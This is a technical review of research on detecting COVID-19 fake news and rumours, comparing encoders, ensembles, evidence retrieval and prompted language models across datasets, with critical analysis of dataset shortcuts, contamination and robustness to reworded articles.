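| True or real items | 2,061 (66.1%) | 5,600 (52.3%) |
| False or fake items | 1,058 | 5,100 |
| Source of the true items | Web crawl | 14 Twitter accounts |
| Source of the false items | The same crawl | Fact-checkers and social media |
| Training, validation and test sets | Each research team makes its own | 6,420, 2,140 and 2,140 |
| Accuracy of a support vector machine | 70.8% | 93.3% |
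| Best accuracy with encoders | 82.4% | 99.0% |

A support vector machine is a simple classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. It was 22 points more accurate on the posts than on the articles, so the gap between the datasets does not depend on encoders.

Other collections have nearly the same title. *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection* (Suprem and Pu, 2022) uses one by Agarwal and another by Patel. The number of items is the safest way to tell which dataset a paper used. CoAID, which has a more distinctive name, contains 4,251 news items about COVID-19 and health, most of them true, along with 926 social media posts and about 296,000 user reactions.

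### Encoders on Koirala's articles

Anggrainingsih and colleagues tested their twelve combinations of encoder and classification head on Koirala's data. Accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 82.4%, compared with 66.1% for always answering "true". RoBERTa with the four-layer head and measures against overfitting did best.

RoBERTa's published scores are consistent with a test set of 306 articles, of which it classified 252 correctly. It found 72 of the 103 false articles, missing 30%, and wrongly flagged 23 of the 203 true ones. DistilBERT with the same head also classified 252 articles correctly, but apparently out of 313, an accuracy of 80.5%. The 95% interval for RoBERTa's accuracy, 78% to 86%, includes the results of all twelve systems.

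Anggrainingsih and colleagues report F1 scores 16 to 19 points higher than that of the previous best system, by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, which had an accuracy of 75.4% and an F1 of 60.9%. However, the earlier system's precision, recall and accuracy are only consistent with each other if its F1 describes the false class alone, whereas the encoders' F1 covers both classes. Calculated over both classes, the earlier system's F1 would be about 72%, so the real improvement is 6 to 8 points.

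### Articles longer than the input limit

Many news articles exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens. The usual solution is to keep only the first 510 tokens (roughly 400 words) plus the two special tokens. Anggrainingsih and colleagues do not specify how they shortened their articles.

Truncation can make a correct label misleading. Suppose an article reports infection figures accurately for 900 words and then recommends a useless cure. Its label is "false", but the part that BERT receives is entirely true. Training on such articles teaches the model to associate ordinary reporting with false news. During testing, the model can classify one correctly only by relying on clues other than the false claim.

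One alternative is to split the article into pieces and combine the model's predictions. A 1,000-word article has about 1,300 tokens, which makes two full pieces and a shorter one. If the model gives these pieces probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 of being false, the average is 0.47 and the article is classified as true. Taking the highest probability would classify the article as false, but it would also misclassify more long true articles, because each extra piece is another chance for a mistake. Training has a similar problem, since every piece inherits the label of the whole article.

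Encoders with a longer input limit, such as ModernBERT, avoid most of these difficulties. Published results on Koirala's data compare encoders and heads but not ways of shortening articles, so they do not show how many errors come from truncation.

### What separates real from fake posts

In the data from Patwa and colleagues, real posts average 32 words and fake posts 22. The most frequent words in real posts include "cases", "tests", "total", "reported" and "confirmed", while those in fake posts include "trump", "says" and "video". These differences come from the sources, since health authorities publish daily figures and fact-checkers write about viral videos and politicians.

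Some items labelled fake are fact-checkers' accurate descriptions of false claims, such as "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19". A model trained on such items can learn to recognise how fact-checkers write headlines.

Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021), in *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, show how easy the distinction is. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on only 64 randomly chosen training posts, and it classified 89% of the test posts correctly. That is far too few posts for a model to learn which claims about COVID-19 are true, but it may be enough to learn what an official announcement looks like.

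### The Constraint 2021 contest

Researchers ran a public contest on this dataset as part of the Constraint workshop. *Overview of CONSTRAINT 2021 Shared Tasks* (Patwa, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2021) reports that 166 teams took part and 114 beat the support vector machine. Each team could submit up to five sets of answers, and its best one counted. The ranking used weighted F1, which weights each class by its number of posts. With classes this balanced, weighted F1 is almost the same as accuracy.

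The top 15 teams scored between 98.27% and 98.69%, which corresponds to 37 and 28 errors on the 2,140 test posts. The 95% interval for the winner's score is about 98.1% to 99.1%, so the order of the leading teams is weak evidence of which method is best.

The winning system, described in *g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021* (Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov, 2020), used COVID-Twitter-BERT, the version of BERT-large with extra pre-training on pandemic tweets. On the validation set, with all text in lower case, its F1 for fake posts was 98.07%, against 97.62% for RoBERTa-large and 96.75% for BERT-base. Replacing links with a placeholder and emoji with words raised its F1 to 98.42%.

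Their final system took a majority vote of three copies of COVID-Twitter-BERT trained with different random seeds. They also trained these copies on the validation posts, which increased the training data by a third. Similar groups of three trained without those posts made seven or eight more errors on the test set. Adding news headlines from CoAID and another collection gave the lowest score of the team's five submissions, 98.18%.

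An ensemble can also average the models' probabilities instead of counting votes. If three models assign probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.95 to a post being fake, a majority vote would label it real, but the average is 0.60, which would label it fake. Das, Basak and Dutta (2021), in *A Heuristic-driven Ensemble Framework for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, averaged the probabilities of four different encoders. The ensemble made 36 errors, compared with 60 for RoBERTa-base, the best single model in their tests.

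The highest score of all comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer-based Language Model Fine-tuning Methods for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*. They made three changes to the training of COVID-Twitter-BERT. They added six words such as "covid19" and "lockdown" to its vocabulary, so that the tokeniser no longer splits them, and varied the temperature of the softmax during training. They also used adversarial training, which shifts the token vectors slightly in the direction that most reduces the probability of the correct label:

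r = −ε g / ‖g‖

Here r is the shift, g is the gradient of the log probability of the correct label with respect to the token vectors, and ε sets the size of the shift. The model is then also trained to classify the altered post correctly. The three changes together reduced errors from 34 to 26, though the new vocabulary alone removed only one. Combining the resulting model with a RoBERTa model reduced errors to 21.

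| System | Accuracy | Errors on 2,140 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.3% | 143 |
| BERT-base (Chen and colleagues) | 97.9% | 46 |
| BERT-large (Chen and colleagues) | 98.0% | 42 |
| Four encoders (Das and colleagues) | 98.3% | 36 |
| COVID-Twitter-BERT (Chen and colleagues) | 98.4% | 34 |
| RoBERTa-large (Chen and colleagues) | 98.6% | 30 |
| Three copies of COVID-Twitter-BERT (contest winner) | 98.7% | 28 |
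| Best combination (Chen and colleagues) | 99.0% | 21 |

Chen and colleagues reported the best result for each model and added altered copies of misclassified validation posts to the training data, so their seven-post lead over the contest winner may be partly luck.

The extra pre-training on pandemic tweets seems to help only a little. COVID-Twitter-BERT made eight fewer errors than BERT-large but four more than RoBERTa-large. *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2021) compared 15 models on five datasets and also found no significant advantage for those tailored to COVID-19. The training set-up can matter more. RoBERTa-base made 60 errors on this test set in Das and colleagues' experiments, 44 in Bang and colleagues' and 35 in Chen and colleagues'.

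Glazkova and colleagues found that the winning system often labelled false reports about the number of infections as real and sometimes labelled true posts about vaccines or politics as fake. These errors follow the topics of the two classes, as one would expect if the model had learned to treat statistics as real and controversy as fake.

### Account names and links

After the contest, Das and colleagues added a rule based on the account names and link domains in the posts. For each name or domain a, they calculated the share of real posts among the training posts that contain it:

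share(a) = real posts with a / (real posts with a + fake posts with a)

If a test post mentions an account, and more than 88% of the training posts that mention that account have the same label, the rule gives the post that label. Otherwise it applies the same test to the domain of any link in the post, and if that fails too, it keeps the ensemble's answer. The rule reduced errors from 36 to 25, a better result than the contest winner's.

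Nearly all the improvement came from link domains, which removed ten errors when used alone, compared with one for account names. Without the 88% threshold, the score fell to about 95.3%, because even weak associations then overrode the encoders' predictions.

These are some of the counts from the training data:

| Account or domain | Posts | Share labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| news.sky | 274 | 100% |
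| medscape.com | 258 | 100% |
| thespoof.com | 253 | 0% |
| newsthump.com | 68 | 0% |
| theguardian.com | 6 | 17% |
| DrTedros (head of the WHO) | 110 | 100% |
| MoHFW_INDIA (India's health ministry) | 162 | 96% |

The first four domains appear in about 13% of all training posts, assuming no post links to more than one of them. The Spoof and NewsThump are satirical websites, so a good part of the "fake" class consists of jokes not meant to deceive anyone. Filtering out satire is reasonable, but recognising it is a different task from checking a serious claim.

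These shares do not measure reliability. For example, five of the six training posts that link to the Guardian are labelled fake, presumably because of how the team found the posts. The rule ignores the Guardian only because its share, 83%, is just below the threshold.

An even odder correction involves a tweet labelled "fake" that invites people to a live discussion about COVID-19 with @drsanjaygupta, the account of CNN's chief medical correspondent. The encoders classified it as real, and the rule changed the prediction to fake because of the account name. This counts as a success on this test set even though the invitation contains no obvious false claim. On live posts, the same rule would classify any invented quotation that mentioned @DrTedros as real.

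Das and colleagues say that account names and link domains are very important for detecting fake news, but their results show that these features are important for recognising where the dataset's posts came from. A follow-up, *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection* (2021), applies the same idea to the publishers and authors of news articles in another dataset, FakeNewsNet.

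Deleting names and links would not solve the problem. Das and colleagues removed them before training their encoders, which still scored 98.3%. The problem is not limited to this dataset. Saenz, Kalathur Gopal and Shukla's *Covid-19 Fake News Infodemic Research Dataset (CoVID19-FNIR Dataset)* takes its fake items from fact-checkers and its true ones from the verified Twitter accounts of news publishers, so a model could probably separate them by style here too.

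### GPT-2 and encoders in a 2026 comparison

Arif, Fodeh-Jarad and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model (LLM) Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, compared four encoders with three models that they call large language models on 6,420 tweets, 3,360 real and 3,060 fake. They cited a different source for the tweets, but the total and both class sizes are the same as in the training set of Patwa and colleagues. They split these tweets again into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

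| Model | Type in the study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Large language model | 96.31% |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 95.32% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 95.32% |
| ALBERT-base | Encoder | 95.32% |
| XLNet | Large language model | 95.32% |
| DistilBERT | Encoder | 95.17% |
| T5 | Large language model | 92.99% |

GPT-2's one-point lead over BERT is about 13 tweets out of 1,284. When Arif and colleagues combined the encoders and tuned the weight of each one, accuracy rose to 96.10%, which reduced GPT-2's lead to about three tweets. GPT-2's figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,284, so they may have calculated it differently from the others.

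Four of the models have identical accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Arif and colleagues suggest that the models converged on similar solutions because the dataset was small and balanced and the settings were similar. But four different networks are unlikely to make exactly the same number of each kind of mistake, so an evaluation error seems at least as likely.

The results are also weak evidence about current large language models. GPT-2, XLNet and T5 date from 2019, like most of the encoders in the comparison, and GPT-2's smallest version is about the size of BERT-base. The study also fine-tuned all seven models on the labelled tweets, so it doesn't test whether a model with more general knowledge can judge a claim without such training.

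The encoders also did worse here than in the 2021 tests, where BERT-base was about 98% accurate. Arif and colleagues had fewer training tweets and removed all numbers from the text. Removing the numbers may have lowered accuracy somewhat, since the official posts typically contain them.

### Why short posts look easier

The experiments of Suprem and Pu help separate the effect of text length from that of the collection method. They fine-tuned COVID-Twitter-BERT on nine COVID-19 datasets and tested each model on its own dataset. Their tweet collection "cov_fn" appears to be the data of Patwa and colleagues, minus the tweets that were no longer available. Here are some of the scores:

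| Dataset | Type of text | Training items | Score on its own test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Articles | 2,500 | 0.98 |
| Agarwal | Titles only | 2,500 | 0.95 |
| Patel | Articles | 31,000 | 0.98 |
| Patel | Titles only | 31,000 | 0.97 |
| Patwa and colleagues | Tweets | 4,000 | 0.96 |
| COVID-19 rumour dataset | Social media posts | 4,500 | 0.83 |
| Hydroxychloroquine tweets | Tweets | 12,500 | 0.54 |

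Full articles were slightly easier to classify than their titles in both collections, and scores for tweets range from 0.54 to 0.96, so short texts are not easier in general. The tweets about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some people promoted as a COVID-19 treatment, originally had labels for the author's stance, so their low score may reflect a different task.

Scores on Koirala's dataset are most likely lower because its true and false articles came through the same crawler and its false class includes partly true articles. The size of the training set doesn't explain the difference. Agarwal's collection has about 2,500 training articles, not many more than the roughly 2,100 that Anggrainingsih and colleagues had, yet the score on it was 0.98. Truncation may add to the difficulty, but it cannot be the main reason, because it would affect the other article collections too.

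Koirala's 82% may therefore be closer to what an encoder can do with fewer clues about the source, though it still comes from a random split.

### Moving a model between COVID-19 datasets

Suprem and Pu also tested each of their nine models on the other eight datasets. The model trained on the tweets of Patwa and colleagues scored 0.96 on its own dataset but between 0.20 and 0.67 on the others, with the lowest score on CoAID. The nine models averaged 0.86 on their own datasets and 0.55 on the others. Some of the higher scores on other datasets are between the titles and full texts of one collection. For example, a model trained on Patel's articles scored 0.86 on the titles. The average of 0.55 may therefore be too high for unrelated datasets.

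Averaged over all 72 pairs, models with a fine-tuned encoder scored 0.55 on other datasets, against 0.50 for models with a frozen encoder and a trained head. On the dataset they were trained for, they scored 0.86 against 0.78. Freezing the encoder therefore doesn't solve the transfer problem. Suprem and Pu warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse on other datasets, and this happened in some pairs. For instance, the tweet model's score on Agarwal's titles fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

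Bang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on Patwa and colleagues' data and tested it on another collection of COVID-19 tweets, which annotators had rated for how much false information each tweet seemed to contain. Its weighted F1 fell from 98.13% to 33.65%. Labelling every tweet "real" would have scored about 79%, because 86% of the tweets in that collection are real.

The model labelled almost everything fake, correctly classifying 99% of the fake tweets but only 20% of the real ones over five runs. It may have learned to associate real posts with the style of health authorities, which ordinary people's accurate tweets don't share. The same association may explain the score of 0.20 on CoAID, where most items are true but few are official announcements.

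Bang and colleagues tried to repair this by removing harmful training posts. They estimated each post's influence by comparing two versions of the network, one trained with the post and one without it:

influence = loss without the post − loss with the post

They measured the loss on validation posts from both collections. A negative value means the training post makes the model's answers worse. Keeping only the 64 most helpful posts raised the weighted F1 on the other collection to 54.33%, compared with 45.45% for 64 random posts, but the score on the original test set fell to 87.69%. The method also requires labelled posts from the other collection, and even its best result is well below the score for always answering "real".

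Suprem and Pu let the model decline to label some posts. Their method groups the training posts into clusters and compares the model's label for a new post with the label of the nearest cluster. The model can abstain if the two labels disagree or the post is too far from the cluster's centre. For a model trained on CoAID, this raised the score on Agarwal's articles from 0.79 to 0.94, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on the tweets of Patwa and colleagues. Suprem and Pu don't report how many posts the model declined to label, so the 0.94 may cover only a small, easy share of the articles.

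None of these experiments trains a detector on earlier pandemic posts and tests it on later ones. The datasets of Koirala and of Patwa and colleagues both end before the first mass vaccination campaigns began in December 2020. They include posts about vaccine trials, but none about side effects among millions of vaccinated people or about the Delta and Omicron variants. The transfer scores above come from datasets that mostly cover the same months of 2020, so scores on claims from 2021 or later could well be lower still.

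## Outside evidence and large generative models

A detector that receives only a post can be no more accurate than the wording allows. Suppose that 100 tweets about different places say, in almost the same words, that a dam has cracked and police are clearing the area, and that 60 of them turn out to be true. A text-only model has no basis for telling the 60 from the 40. Its best policy is to answer "true" every time, which is right 60 times. In general:

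highest possible accuracy = average over posts x of maxᵧ p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the share of posts with wording x that have label y. A larger encoder or better training can bring a model closer to this ceiling, but only extra information can raise it. Some researchers retrieve web pages and give them to the encoder along with the post. Others use a large generative model, which was trained on far more text and may have retained facts relevant to the claim.

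### Web evidence for PHEME rumours

For *PHEMEPlus*, Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues (2022) searched Google for each of the 1,972 rumours in the five large PHEME events. They limited each search to pages from before the day of the tweet, because later articles often report how the rumour ended and would not be available to a live system. They collected 16,927 articles, up to ten per rumour, and only two rumours had none.

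They also compared ways of turning a tweet into a query. Searching with the whole tweet, without links and user names, returned slightly more relevant pages than two methods that cut it down to its main phrases. The links that people had posted in their replies were a poor substitute, since many led to videos or other social media posts.

Ten articles are too long for BERT, so a program selects five sentences. It extracts the subjects, verbs and objects from the articles, drops common words, and scores each sentence by how many of the remaining words also occur in the tweet. It ignores sentences of fewer than five tokens and deducts 2% of a sentence's score for each word beyond 20. BERT or RoBERTa then labels the tweet five times, each time joined to a different sentence, and the most frequent label becomes the final answer.

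Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues trained on four events and tested on the fifth, with the labels true, false and unverified. These are the F1 scores for each held-out event, with the published macro F1 in the last column:

| Model and input | Charlie Hebdo | Ferguson | Germanwings | Ottawa | Sydney | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rumour | 30.6 | 13.4 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| BERT, evidence | 26.8 | 4.5 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 30.7 | 29.5 |
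| BERT, both | 31.7 | 17.4 | 21.3 | 40.6 | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| RoBERTa, rumour | 29.0 | 11.3 | 26.0 | 42.0 | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| RoBERTa, evidence | 28.8 | 2.8 | 25.2 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| RoBERTa, both | 30.6 | 18.3 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 34.7 | 42.1 |
| NLI-SAN, both | 35.4 | 25.6 | 36.5 | 59.1 | 45.8 | 40.5 |

Evidence raised RoBERTa's macro F1 by 9.0 points but BERT's by only 0.7. Nearly two thirds of RoBERTa's gain came from false rumours, where its F1 rose from 21.1 to 38.4. This makes sense if tweets that conflict with news reports are more likely to be false. However, evidence lowered RoBERTa's score on Ottawa and cut BERT's by ten points on Germanwings. The scores are reported without any measure of variation between runs. They are also low. On Sydney, RoBERTa with evidence scored 34.7, while always answering "true" would score about 28.

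NLI-SAN is a network that also receives the output of a model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Its overall score of 40.5 is not directly comparable with RoBERTa's 42.1, because it is the mean of five event scores, while the other rows average the F1 of the three labels. NLI-SAN scores higher when both are averaged over events (40.5 against 31.7), but RoBERTa scores higher when both are averaged over labels (42.1 against 30.5), so it is unclear from these results which is better.

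Evidence is hard to retrieve for breaking news. One tweet in the dataset reports that the Charlie Hebdo suspects have taken a hostage in a town northeast of Paris. The search for evidence covers only pages from before 9 January 2015, the day of the siege, so it can return background on the attack but nothing that confirms the hostage-taking. The date limit keeps the test fair, but it also means that the evidence often doesn't address the claim.

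### Three ways to use a generative model

A generative model continues a text, so it can classify a post when prompted for a label. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction, the label names and the post, but no examples, and leaves its weights unchanged. The result depends on what the model associates with words such as "rumour", which may differ from what the annotators meant.

Few-shot prompting adds some labelled posts to the instruction to show the model how the dataset uses its labels. A program can choose these examples separately for each new post, for instance by searching the training set for similar posts.

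Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, as it does for BERT. For a model with billions of weights, researchers often use LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 32, A and B together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many. The constant α sets the size of the correction. To get a label, the program can apply a softmax to the model's scores for the next words "fake" and "real", as a classification head would.

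### Prompted models on PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16

*Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* compares RoBERTa with three OpenAI models on random splits. The first column below covers a small English part of PHEME with the labels true, false and unverified. The other two use four labels, and the last merges Twitter15 and Twitter16. The scores are macro F1:

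| Model | PHEME, three-way | PHEME, four-way | Twitter15 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on source posts | 36.4 | 65.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples, source post only | 40.4 | 42.2 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 22.4 | 28.4 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 34.6 | 22.9 | 26.6 |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieved examples | 52.2 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| GPT-2 with trained additions, post and replies | 67.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 |

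On the two larger datasets, RoBERTa scored more than 20 points higher than every model prompted without examples. On the small one, GPT-3.5 scored four points higher than RoBERTa, which had only about 190 training posts. The accuracies on that dataset are consistent with a test set of 60 posts, so this difference is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 is better.

GPT-4o, the most capable of the three OpenAI models, scored lower than GPT-3.5 in every column. On four-way PHEME its accuracy was 60.8%, close to the 62.6% from always answering "non-rumour", so it probably gave that answer nearly every time. General ability does not help much in guessing where the annotators drew the line between a rumour and ordinary news.

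Labelled examples made up most of the shortfall. GPT-3.5 gained 12 to 26 points when a program added training posts to the prompt that were similar in emotional tone to the post being classified. Some of this gain may come from the random split, since a retrieved example can be another post about the same story, with its label. The trained GPT-2 system did best, but it also used the replies. Bi-GCN, a graph network that uses replies without a generative model, scored almost as high on four-way PHEME (70.7).

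The ranking changed on RumourEval 2019, a verification contest with a fixed test set, where GPT-3.5 had a macro F1 of 35.4 and RoBERTa had 19.3. Both scores are poor for three labels. A prompted model isn't trained on the training posts, so its performance doesn't drop when the test posts differ from them.

*LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* shows how much the choice of model matters. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, two Chinese models, to separate rumours from non-rumours in the five PHEME events with a basic prompt:

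| Event | DeepSeek-V3: rumours found | DeepSeek-V3: non-rumours recognised | Qwen-Plus: rumours found | Qwen-Plus: non-rumours recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 15.5% | 83.2% | 92.3% | 21.8% |
| Ferguson | 41.6% | 89.8% | 88.7% | 34.5% |
| Germanwings | 23.1% | 91.8% | 94.1% | 19.2% |
| Ottawa | 16.8% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 26.7% |
| Sydney | 33.1% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 31.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 classified most posts as non-rumours, while Qwen-Plus classified most as rumours. Weighted by event size, their accuracies were about 64.5% and 48.3%, both below the 66.0% from always answering "non-rumour". Their macro F1 scores were roughly 54 and 47. Neither model used PHEME labels, so the fair comparison is with BERT tested on an event absent from its training data, where it scored 70.7.

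The researchers attribute the opposite biases to differences in training data and reinforcement learning. They got better results from DeepSeek-V3 by using it as one input among several. With a more detailed prompt, it estimated the probability of a rumour for each chain of replies, and a graph network then used these estimates. On PHEME, this raised Bi-GCN's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.2%, while averaging the two models' probabilities gave 83.0%.

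Prompting has a clearer advantage when labels are scarce. In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, ChatGPT beat existing early-detection systems by up to 33.3% on PHEME and 10.3% on COVID-19 tweets when those systems had only a few training examples. Mistral, a smaller model, also beat them all on PHEME. Those systems were specialised early detectors, so the result doesn't show how a fine-tuned RoBERTa would do with the same few labels.

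### Sorting replies to false claims

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models on a related task, using 900 Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false. One was that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. Two annotators marked whether each comment spread the claim, corrected it or did neither. This is closer to classifying stance towards a rumour than to judging whether the rumour is true.

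The researchers prompted the generative models twice, once with generic labels such as "spreads misinformation" and once with labels written for each claim. The table gives the macro F1 averaged over the three claims, and the time per comment:

| Model | Generic labels | Labels for each claim | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.62 | – | 0.007 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.59 | – | 0.004 |
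| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 10.5 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 9.0 |

Lee and colleagues compare RoBERTa's 0.62 with a best prompted result of 0.50. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.57 with more specific labels, so much of RoBERTa's lead over it came from the wording of the prompt. With generic labels, Sonnet rarely recognised comments that spread a claim (F1 of 0.17). It also refused to label five of the 900 comments. The 0.57 is somewhat optimistic, though, because the researchers wrote the specific labels after looking through the annotated comments.

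The encoders also had an advantage, because they were trained on 240 comments about each of three claims and tested on other comments about the same claims. For a new claim, the prompted models would need only a description of it, while RoBERTa might lose much of its lead.

### Generative models with evidence

More information in the prompt does not always help. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 did worse when given retrieved news reports than when judging the claim alone. Reports can contradict each other or concern a different point, and the model has to weigh them.

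In *RoE-FND*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how a generative model weighs evidence by keeping a record of its past mistakes. The model first analyses labelled training claims. When it gets one wrong, it writes a second analysis using the correct label, compares the two and records what went wrong. For a new claim, it writes an argument for each possible verdict, retrieves the notes on the most similar past case and picks the better argument. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but it still needs labelled examples.

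With GPT-4o-mini and the evidence supplied in each dataset, this system was 89.1% accurate on the Chinese dataset CHEF, where the best trained detector reached 78.9%. On claims from the fact-checking site Snopes it led by 86.0% to 84.1%, or about 16 claims out of 868. On PolitiFact it trailed by 71.2% to 72.9%. Prompting the same kind of model directly was much less accurate. DeepSeek-V3 was 73.6% accurate on Snopes, where always giving the more common answer would be right about 71% of the time, judging from the model's precision and recall. On PolitiFact, where the classes are balanced, it was 47.0% accurate.

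The system's main strength was transfer between datasets. MUSER, the trained detector with the highest accuracy on both Snopes and PolitiFact, fell from 72.9% to 66.7% on PolitiFact when it was trained on Snopes instead, losing 27% of its margin over random guessing. Yang and colleagues' system fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%, losing less than 5% of its margin.

### Benchmarks older than the model

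Part of that stability may come from memory. GPT-4o-mini's training data very probably included pages from Snopes and PolitiFact, so it may have contained the verdicts on some test claims. PHEME has the same problem. Its events date from 2014 and 2015, so years of articles about how they ended, including the fact that Prince did not play the concert in Toronto, were available for training any recent generative model. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues could use a date limit to keep later articles out of their search results, but nobody can apply one to a model that has already been trained.

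Knowing the outcome should help a model judge whether a rumour was true, but it may hurt rumour detection. A claim that officials confirmed ten years ago looks like ordinary news to a model trained since then, but its correct PHEME label is still "rumour" if it was unconfirmed at the time. DeepSeek-V3's results partly fit this explanation. It found the most rumours in Ferguson, where 94% were never resolved, and few in Ottawa, where 70% proved true. But it also found a third of the rumours in Sydney, where 73% were true.

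A test for this must first establish when a model's training data ends. The developer may not give a date, or may give an imprecise one. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates the date by asking models about recent events and finding the point where their knowledge runs out.

*DCR* (2025) directly measures how strongly a model has already been exposed to a benchmark, in this case LIAR2, a fake-news dataset with six labels. Before the researchers added any test data to its training, Qwen2.5-7B had a contamination score of 57.0%, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0%. Even after they trained models on the test data, the best reached only about 45 to 50% accuracy. Exposure to a benchmark is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not guarantee a high score.

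The most direct solution is to use claims that appeared after the model's training data ends. *LiveFact* (2026) adds recent news every month and supplies the evidence as it stood at different times, so that a model has to work with incomplete information, as it would during a breaking story. However, *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could settle some claims from recent fact-checks with older facts, because the claims concerned historical events or established policies, or combined facts that were already public.

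A fair check on one model would compare its accuracy on claims from before and after its cut-off, and do the same for a fine-tuned encoder whose pre-training and labelled data predate both groups. The encoder shows whether the later claims are simply harder:

memory effect ≈ (model before − model after) − (encoder before − encoder after)

If the generative model falls from 85% to 70% and the encoder from 75% to 68%, remembered outcomes probably account for about 8 points (15 − 7) of the generative model's drop. The comparisons on PHEME and the Twitter datasets above do not include this check. The prompted models in them did badly anyway, so memory cannot have helped them much.

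### Posts that a language model wrote or reworded

Most of the training data for these detectors predates tools that can rewrite a false story in any tone within seconds. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, measured the effect on two collections of news articles, one political (PolitiFact) and one about celebrities (GossipCop). They trained on older articles and tested on the latest 20%. They then had a language model make the real test articles more negative and the fake ones more positive, while keeping the facts. The scores are macro F1:

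| Detector | PolitiFact: original → reworded | GossipCop: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog, RoBERTa trained on varied styles | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

When the articles were reworded, RoBERTa dropped 21.5 points on PolitiFact, or roughly 19 of the 90 test articles, and 16.1 on GossipCop. The prompted models dropped only 4 to 5.5 points, which made Llama a better choice than plain RoBERTa for reworded political articles. On GossipCop, Llama's score could not drop much because it was barely better than guessing before the rewording, and RoBERTa still scored higher after its drop.

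Some of the drop may have occurred because rewording introduced errors into test articles labelled "real". An expert compared 30 political articles with their reworded versions, ten for each tone, and found changed facts in up to three articles per tone, most often when the new tone was negative.

Llama did worst on articles in a neutral tone. It classified as real 10 of the 22 fake political articles it had previously detected, and its macro F1 fell from 72.7 to 59.3. The model had apparently associated calm writing with reliable news.

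To restore accuracy, Tahmasebi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on neutral versions of the training articles and neutralised each new article before classifying it. Their detector's macro F1 was 87.8 on the neutral PolitiFact articles, close to its 89.9 on the originals, and 78.3 on the neutral GossipCop articles. SheepDog, which was trained to handle changes of style but not this change of tone, scored only 39.6 on the neutral GossipCop articles because it labelled 93% of the real ones fake.

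*MANTIS* (2026) uses several kinds of rewording in training, covering style, emotion and how strongly a text urges people to share it. For each article, the training program finds the reworded version with the highest loss and trains on that version together with the original:

L = λ L_original + (1 − λ) L_worst

On GossipCop, λ was 0.714, so the original articles still counted for most of the loss. The test measure was the share of correctly classified articles that were misclassified after at least one of three rewordings. On GossipCop it fell from 8.6% with SheepDog to 5.1%, but on PolitiFact it fell only from 8.6% with the best earlier method to 7.5%. This approach needs no rewriting once the detector is in use, so it takes less computation to run than the method of Tahmasebi and colleagues.

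*MANTIS* also reports that prompted models lost more accuracy than fine-tuned ones, the opposite of what Tahmasebi and colleagues found. The direction of the rewording may explain the difference. The initial tests in *MANTIS* gave fake news a sober tone and real news a sensational one, which is the hardest combination for a model that treats calm writing as reliable. The earlier comparison made both kinds of article emotional. Therefore, neither type of detector is robust in general, and a test with only one kind of rewording can favour either.

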